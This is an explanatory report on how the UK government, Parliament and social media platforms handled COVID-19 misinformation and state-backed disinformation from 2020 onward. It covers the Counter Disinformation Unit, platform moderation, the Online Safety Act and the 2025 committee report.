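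Either version is a poor measure of how many people saw the stories. The institute's briefings at the time measured the "distribution network" of state-backed outlets by adding up the followers of the accounts, pages and groups that shared their stories. Somebody who follows five of them is counted five times, even if they scroll past every story. Engagement is somewhat better evidence, and according to Chatham House, the Oxford researchers found that the networks of Chinese, Russian, Iranian and Turkish outlets were generating millions of engagements. But fake accounts can also produce engagement. In 2021 Howard and his colleagues identified 62 accounts, some posing as British users, that were amplifying Chinese diplomats in London.

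Many covert accounts reached hardly anyone. On 12 June 2020, eight days after the second hearing, Twitter announced it had removed 23,750 accounts at the core of a Chinese state operation and about 150,000 more that boosted them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute studied the core accounts and found that most had no followers. This was the cheap mass production that Howard had described, but the accounts tweeted mainly in Chinese. The institute had also found unidentified Chinese-speaking operators using automated accounts to spread genuine criticism of America's handling of the pandemic. This was deceptive but not disinformation in Wardle's sense, because the content wasn't false.

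Later research on persuasion suggests that the openly state-run media may matter more than the fake accounts. For *Questioning More* (2021), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter showed Americans stories from RT. Those who read them became 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want the United States to give up its role as a cooperative global leader, even when told that the Russian government funded RT. Their opinion of Russia's government did not improve. In a 2024 study across 19 countries, Daniel Mattingly and colleagues found that Chinese state media moved the average participant from slightly preferring the American political and economic model to slightly preferring China's.

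By contrast, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's covert Twitter accounts in the 2016 American election and found no meaningful link between exposure to them and changes in attitudes or voting. They also found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. None of these studies dealt with COVID-19 in Britain, and participants in the two experiments had to read material they might never have chosen. Howard warned the MPs that nobody knew how much of this people took in, and that is still true for the pandemic.

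### What the companies did about it

The platforms' rules dealt mainly with fake accounts. Leslie Miller of YouTube told Knight that the company looked for signs of coordination and deception, whatever the country, and had removed more than 1,000 channels on that basis. A good argument for this test is that YouTube can apply it without deciding what is true or which governments are hostile. Miller referred the MPs to a late-May blog post in which Google explained that most of the roughly 1,000 channels it had removed since March had posted spam with no political content. A small subset carried political material, mostly in Chinese. The removals therefore show little about what British viewers were being told in English about the virus.

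Twitter went further. Nick Pickles said that since 2019 it had banned state-controlled media from buying adverts, although they could keep their accounts, and that it had published archives of tweets from operations it attributed to states including China, Russia and Iran. He thought that better detection of fake accounts was pushing states towards using their diplomats and official media. He argued that moderation was the wrong tool against these, and that governments should answer them openly. This argument suited Twitter, but he had a point, because if a Chinese ambassador makes a false claim under his own name, voters can see who is speaking and a British minister can reply.

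The scale of the covert problem was harder to establish. When Philip Davies asked Katy Minshall of Twitter what proportion came from bots or anonymous accounts, she gave no figure but said outside research increasingly showed that people had overstated the number of bots, often by mistaking humans for them. Twitter had challenged 3.4 million accounts for suspicious behaviour in conversations about COVID-19, but a challenge is only a check, so the figure does not show how many were fake or which belonged to states.

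Knight objected that none of this stopped repackaging. Academics had told him that people were routinely re-uploading Chinese state media and RT content to YouTube, and he put the same point to Pickles. Howard had explained in April that this was easy because YouTube took a day or two to assess a video flagged by users, and the uploader could then change the title slightly and post it again. Miller admitted that keeping ahead was a challenge. Pickles said that Twitter's job was to stop such actors from buying reach and to close their fake accounts, and that advertising firms also needed regulating. Neither offered a solution for viewers who like an RT clip and upload it under their own names, because those viewers are not hiding their identity.

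Ofcom later revoked the British television licences of two state broadcasters for reasons other than COVID-19 misinformation. CGTN lost its licence in February 2021 because the company holding it did not control the channel's content, and RT lost its licence in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. YouTube also blocked RT's channels that month. Twitter began labelling state media in August 2020 but removed the labels in April 2023, under Elon Musk.

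### The Counter Disinformation Unit

Ministers activated the DCMS-led Counter Disinformation Unit for the pandemic on 5 March 2020, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. The unit had operated during the European and general elections of 2019. Knight asked why ministers had waited when false claims had been spreading since January, and Dowden replied that existing teams had already been watching for them. The unit brought together staff from DCMS, the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and Number 10 at no additional cost, and sent daily updates to the officials managing the pandemic.

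Dowden (2020) told the Commons Petitions Committee in April that when the government found a false claim, it could rebut it on social media, promote official health advice, or work with a platform to remove the post or show it to fewer people. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, said in the Home Affairs Committee's *Home Office preparedness for Covid-19 (Coronavirus)* (2020) that the unit passed worrying posts to the platforms and asked them to remove any that broke the platforms' rules. She acknowledged that in many cases misinformation did not break those rules.

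On 30 April Knight suggested that the unit was dealing with ten instances of disinformation a day. The figure probably referred to a separate team, the Cabinet Office's Rapid Response Unit, which Dowden said was responding to up to 70 incidents a week. Howard told Knight that the government's effort had been strong but needed to be stronger, because the companies did not share enough data or act in the public interest. When they released details of Russian accounts, they left out the accounts' interactions with British users, and the information could arrive years late. A government had the authority to collect data that a university could not.

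The MPs, however, thought the unit duplicated the work of independent fact-checkers. Experts had told them that DCMS would do better to help researchers obtain data. The criticism about duplication seems right for everyday rumours, since Full Fact could explain that gargling salt water does not prevent COVID-19 without a government department checking it as well, and people who distrust ministers might be more willing to listen. It is less convincing for covert state campaigns, where officials may have intelligence that charities cannot see. The MPs and Howard did, however, want much the same thing on data.

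### Did it monitor the government's critics?

A more serious complaint emerged in June 2023, when *The Telegraph* reported that the unit had monitored critics of pandemic policy, including the epidemiologist Carl Heneghan, the researcher Alexandre de Figueiredo and Molly Kingsley, who had campaigned to keep schools open. The unit had also logged comments by the Conservative MP David Davis and commissioned reports from Logically, an artificial intelligence firm. These critics were lawfully debating government policy, not running fake Russian or Chinese accounts.

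The government replied within days in its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*. It maintained that the unit studied trends in public posts and had never monitored individuals. The unit referred a post to a platform only if the post posed a demonstrable risk to public health, safety or national security and appeared to break the platform's terms. The platform then decided what to do. The unit did not refer posts by journalists, politicians or political parties. Over 95% of its referrals since the invasion of Ukraine had concerned state-backed disinformation.

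That last figure is not relevant to the complaint, which was about the pandemic, because it starts in February 2022. Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) also disputed the description of the unit's purpose. The campaign group argued that the unit's own reports showed it looking well beyond artificial manipulation and disinformation. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as monitoring. An official who summarises a popular argument against lockdown will probably name the people making it and may not consider this monitoring, but Kingsley could reasonably disagree.

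Being named in a report is much less serious than having a post removed at the government's request. Platforms were free to refuse such requests, but DCMS was also preparing the law that would regulate them, so its requests carried more weight than an ordinary user's complaint. Only the full record of referrals could show how the unit used that influence, and ministers have cited national security when MPs pressed them for more detail.

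The Culture, Media and Sport Committee criticised this lack of transparency in its April 2024 report *Trusted voices* and called for an independent review of the unit's activities and strategy, to report within 12 months. Dinenage, who had defended the unit as a minister, by then chaired the committee. The unit had become the National Security Online Information Team, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Michelle Donelan, who ran that department until July 2024, had reportedly tried several times to disband the unit.

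The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) covers the team alongside foreign interference, as part of the response to disinformation campaigns. The committee held that neither government nor private companies should be arbiters of truth, but wanted them to work together against misinformation that algorithms amplify. The team has to balance these demands. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark described its remit as analysing public online narratives relevant to national security and public safety, where ministers see a high risk of false information affecting people in the UK.

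This can still include domestic politics. The team monitored posts during the riots of August 2024 and emailed TikTok with concerns about, among other things, claims that the police were treating some groups more leniently than others. The US House Judiciary Committee published the emails a year later.

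## Who should decide what is harmful: the recommendations and the law that followed

The MPs made 23 recommendations in July 2020, four of which are highlighted in the House of Commons summary. Ministers should choose the online harms regulator at once and introduce legislation that autumn. Parliament should help decide which harms the law would cover, including disinformation. The law should provide for significant fines, disruption of a company's business and, ultimately, prison sentences where there was evidence of wrongdoing. The government should publish a media literacy strategy by September, and report by the end of the next academic year on how far schools had adopted its guidance on teaching online safety.

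Lawyers at Linklaters thought the recommendations looked very similar to the government's own proposals. They were similar in structure, since ministers already planned a regulator and a duty of care, but the MPs disagreed with ministers about who should decide which lawful posts were harmful. The government would have left the scope of the rules to the regulator and much of the detail to the companies, whereas the MPs wanted Parliament to set the scope. They also wanted the regulator to judge whether each company's policies were good enough and, according to SCL, to be able to impose minimum standards across platforms.

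### Whose rules?

Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, set out the government's position in a letter to Yvette Cooper on 27 May 2020. She wrote that companies would decide what legal content to accept, as long as they took reasonable steps to protect children. They would have to publish clear terms and enforce them consistently. The regulator would examine companies' systems rather than punish them for particular posts. The advantage is that no official has to rule on whether a lawful opinion may appear online. The drawback is that a site with almost no rules could comply fully while being full of false cures, because it would have little to enforce.

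The MPs thought company rules were too weak to serve as the legal standard. They feared that the new law would leave out misinformation, which they called a serious omission, according to Wiggin's *House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Select Committee publishes report*. Thomas Knowles, the paramedic, had told them that at present anyone could only "ask nicely" for platforms to remove things. The MPs also argued that Parliament's involvement would protect free expression, because elected members would set the limits in public.

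Facebook said it welcomed regulation but would not commit to a duty of care. Kevin Brennan asked Richard Earley about this four times on 30 April, and Earley told the DCMS Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation that it depended on how the government framed the duty. His letter of 14 May gave much the same answer. This was evasive, but ministers had not yet published the wording, and a duty to run sensible systems would burden Facebook far less than liability for every harmful post. After ministers published the draft bill, Facebook told the parliamentary committee examining it that it shared the bill's aims, but that the draft had become so complicated that it risked missing them.

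Free-expression groups objected to the state putting any pressure on lawful speech. That December, the digital rights organisation GPD responded to the government's fuller plan in *The UK government's full response to the Online Harms White Paper* (2020), warning of "serious risks" to freedom of expression and privacy. Such critics mainly worry that a company will delete whatever looks doubtful if it can be fined for leaving up too much but not for deleting too much. The state would then be suppressing speech it could not prosecute, without the speaker ever getting a hearing before a judge.

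The Free Speech Union later also disputed that misinformation does as much harm as MPs assume. It has a point about the 2020 inquiry, because the witnesses could not quantify the harm. However, the vaccine trial by Loomba and colleagues did find that false posts change people's intentions. The argument about incentives is harder to answer. The best reply is that companies were already deleting lawful posts under rules they wrote in private, sometimes after a referral from the Counter Disinformation Unit, and a list debated in Parliament would at least be public.

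The press reform campaign Hacked Off thought the MPs had overlooked newspapers as an important source of misinformation. Its *Response to comments from DCMS Committee Chair Julian Knight MP* described newspapers' social media pages and comment sections as hotbeds of conspiracy theories about 5G, but gave no figures. It argued that a paper with millions of readers should face at least as much scrutiny as a person with ten followers. The Society of Editors instead wanted a specific exemption for mainstream media, as Meadows (2020) explains in *Quality journalism plays 'critical role' in tackling misinformation, government confirms*. The MPs were closer to the editors, since they wanted platforms to give established journalism more prominence.

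### Two videos about lockdown

In June, Philip Davies asked Leslie Miller of YouTube what would happen if he uploaded a video arguing that lockdown was ridiculous and should not be happening. Miller told the DCMS Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation that the video could stay up, but that YouTube would remove it if he contradicted the health authorities by claiming that social distancing did nothing.

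This distinction is sensible, because the first video gives an opinion about what the government should do, while the second makes a factual claim that could get a viewer infected. In practice, opinions and factual claims are hard to separate, because people who oppose a lockdown usually argue that it doesn't work. In January 2021 YouTube removed the entire channel of TalkRadio, an Ofcom-licensed station whose presenters had criticised lockdown, and restored it within a day.

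Under the government's 2020 proposals, YouTube would have made both decisions. The regulator would have checked only whether YouTube applied its rule consistently, and a rival could legally have allowed both videos. Under the MPs' scheme, Parliament could have listed dangerous health misinformation as a harm, and the regulator could then have told every large platform to act on the distancing video. The lockdown video should have been safe if Parliament drafted the list tightly. GPD would worry that a nervous company would remove both. Hacked Off would ask why a newspaper should be free to publish either one on its own website.

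### The laboratory claim

Philip Howard told the MPs on 30 April that roughly a quarter of the population believed the virus had been created in a laboratory and released, by accident or on purpose. He cited this as a sign of how far low-quality information had spread. He also described a state-backed story that a western laboratory had made the virus to attack minorities or foreign governments.

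Nobody has produced good evidence that the virus was a western weapon, but official bodies came to treat an accident at a Chinese laboratory as an open question. In March 2021 a World Health Organisation mission called such an accident "extremely unlikely", but the organisation's director-general responded that it needed further investigation. That August, four American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin, with low confidence, and one leaned towards a laboratory accident. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence. In June 2025 the World Health Organisation's advisory group found that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the data the group had requested.

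Facebook had consulted health authorities before it briefly banned claims that the virus was man-made. Giving the decision to somebody else would not have avoided this mistake. Parliament did not know where the virus came from either, and a regulator looking for an authority to follow would probably have chosen the World Health Organisation.

A test based on physical danger works better than one based on truth. Believing in a laboratory leak might make someone more hostile to Chinese people, which matters, but it does not lead them to drink methanol or refuse an ambulance. Someone who believes distancing is useless may well infect a relative. Knowles had made roughly this distinction in his evidence.

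Even so, official advice on physical danger can change. British officials discouraged the public from wearing masks in the spring of 2020, but England made face coverings compulsory in shops on 24 July, three days after the MPs published their report. A rule against contradicting the health authorities could have applied to people who recommended masks in March.

### What ministers accepted and then removed

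The government replied on 14 October 2020 that legislation would not be ready until the following year, and still did not name a regulator. Julian Knight called the delay "unjustifiable", as Meadows reported.

Two months later the MPs got much of what they had asked for. On 15 December ministers confirmed Ofcom as the regulator and, according to Computer Weekly, planned fines of up to £18 million or 10% of turnover. Hansard's *Online Harms Consultation* (2020) records Knight asking Oliver Dowden in the Commons whether the law would cover misinformation. Dowden replied that it would cover anti-vaccine content that harmed individuals, and that he expected to make this a priority in secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers draft and Parliament approves. In the DCMS Committee's *Chair comments on Online Harms legislation* (2020), Knight credited him with accepting Parliament's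 role and the inclusion of harmful misinformation, but regretted that criminal liability would be a last resort. Full Fact complained that the plan was unclear about which misinformation it covered and what companies should do about it.

The draft bill of May 2021 and the bill of March 2022 kept duties on content that was legal for adults, though these were milder than many people on either side suggested. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risk from listed kinds of legal content and explain in their terms how they treated each one, but they would not have had to delete any of it. In July 2022 ministers published a provisional list, which included demonstrably false health claims, such as advice to drink bleach to cure cancer, and some vaccine misinformation, but not "genuine debate". The list might have covered the distancing video but would not have covered Davies's lockdown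 video, and YouTube could lawfully have kept both.

Opposition grew that summer. Kemi Badenoch, then running for the Conservative leadership, said the government should not be "legislating for hurt feelings". In November 2022 Michelle Donelan, by then culture secretary, removed the duties on content that was legal for adults, arguing that they would encourage companies to delete too much. She proposed instead that companies remove illegal content, follow their own terms of service and give adults tools to filter certain material. Dinenage had described a similar approach in May 2020, and the MPs had rejected it as inadequate. Parliament passed the bill in that form, so it did have a say in which harms the law would cover, and it left out most misinformation.

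### What the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act, which affects false claims in a few specific ways, became law on 26 October 2023. Ofcom could enforce its duties on illegal content from March 2025, more than four and a half years after the MPs asked for legislation by autumn 2020.

Section 179 created an offence of false communications, which a person commits by sending a message they know to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. Most people who share health misinformation believe it, so they commit no offence. During the riots of August 2024, a court jailed a man in Derby for three months after he pretended on a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him. Police also arrested a woman in Cheshire who had posted a false name for the Southport attacker, with the words "if this is true",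 but took no further action for lack of evidence. Prosecutors would also struggle to find enough evidence against nearly everyone who forwarded the advice to gargle salt water.

The offence also places few duties on platforms. They must remove such a message swiftly once they know about it, but need not look for it. They have stronger duties on foreign interference, an offence under the National Security Act 2023. The Online Safety Act treats that offence as a priority, so platforms must work to prevent users from encountering such content. Foreign interference requires a link to a foreign power, so a British viewer who re-uploads a Russia Today clip simply because they agree with it would not normally commit the offence.

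The Act goes further for children. Platforms that children are likely to use must protect them from posts encouraging anyone to swallow a physically harmful substance, which would include a post recommending disinfectant as a cure for COVID-19. Platforms have no equivalent duty to adults. The largest platforms must help adults filter some kinds of content, but misinformation is not one of them.

Both of Davies's videos and the laboratory claim would therefore be legal for adults. YouTube may remove any of them or leave them all up, and the Act does not require it to replace the COVID-19 rules it has dropped. The largest services will have to apply their own terms consistently, but only after Ofcom has listed those services on a register. A legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, delayed the register, and in late 2025 Ofcom was aiming to publish it in July 2026.

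The MPs got more of what they wanted on penalties. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to cut off its payment services or block access to its site. Managers can go to prison for up to two years for offences such as giving Ofcom false information or disobeying certain orders to protect children. None of these penalties applies to ignoring lawful misinformation among adults, because companies have no duty to deal with it.

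John Nicolson had argued in June 2020 that heavy fines worked in Germany, where he said they had made Facebook hire more moderators. By then Germany had fined Facebook only €2 million under the relevant law, for incomplete reporting, so the threat of a €50 million maximum probably mattered more than the fine itself. The German law also applied only to posts that were already illegal, so it didn't show how to deal with lawful health claims.

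Hacked Off got none of what it wanted from the Act, which exempts recognised news publishers from the false communications offence. The platform duties also do not cover comments beneath articles on those publishers' own sites.

Ministers published their media literacy strategy in July 2021, ten months after the MPs' deadline. The draft bill had included a new duty on media literacy, but in May 2022 the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater said that it seemed to have disappeared (Hansard, 2022). The final Act restored a version of it. Ofcom must help the public understand disinformation and misinformation and judge whether content is reliable. It must also take advice from an expert committee on disinformation and misinformation. The expert committee's first chair, Richard Allan, was a Facebook executive when the DCMS committee questioned him in 2018.

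The Act also contains a power that a minister might well use in another pandemic. If there is a threat to public health, the technology secretary can direct Ofcom to give priority to media literacy and to make platforms state publicly what they are doing about the threat. A platform could meet this requirement even if it was doing very little.

### The 2025 report and the replies to it

MPs returned to the subject after the riots of 2024. False claims about the man who had murdered three girls in Southport had spread within hours, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that recommendation algorithms had helped drive the unrest, as the law firm Lewis Silkin recounts. In July 2025 the committee found that the Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the regime had "major holes" and that evidence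 from regulators and ministers had been confused and contradictory, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*.

Several of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's proposals went beyond those of 2020. It wanted the law to treat platforms as publishers, so that Ofcom could fine them for failing to take appropriate measures against significant harm. It also wanted users to be able to delete the data used to recommend content to them, and public authorities to have access to the algorithms. The committee found that platforms and advertisers were "unable or unwilling" to stop false content from earning money, five years after MPs had asked Google about the same problem.

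The government and Ofcom agreed with many of the conclusions but rejected several recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation*. Ministers refused to pass a law covering generative AI platforms. The committee had good reason to ask for one, because Parliament designed the Act mainly around posts and search results, and a chatbot can give someone false medical advice that no user posted. In February 2026 ministers promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but those duties would not cover most bad advice about paracetamol, because it is legal.

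In May 2026, Onwurah returned to the government's reply in a letter mainly about social media's effects on young people. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), she pointed out that ministers had accepted almost all of the 2025 report's conclusions, and called it unacceptable that companies were neither accountable for the harms nor responsible for preventing them. Meta had told her committee that its algorithm could reduce engagement with a post by ranking it lower, but the Act does not require Meta to do this when the post is lawful misinformation and the reader is an adult.
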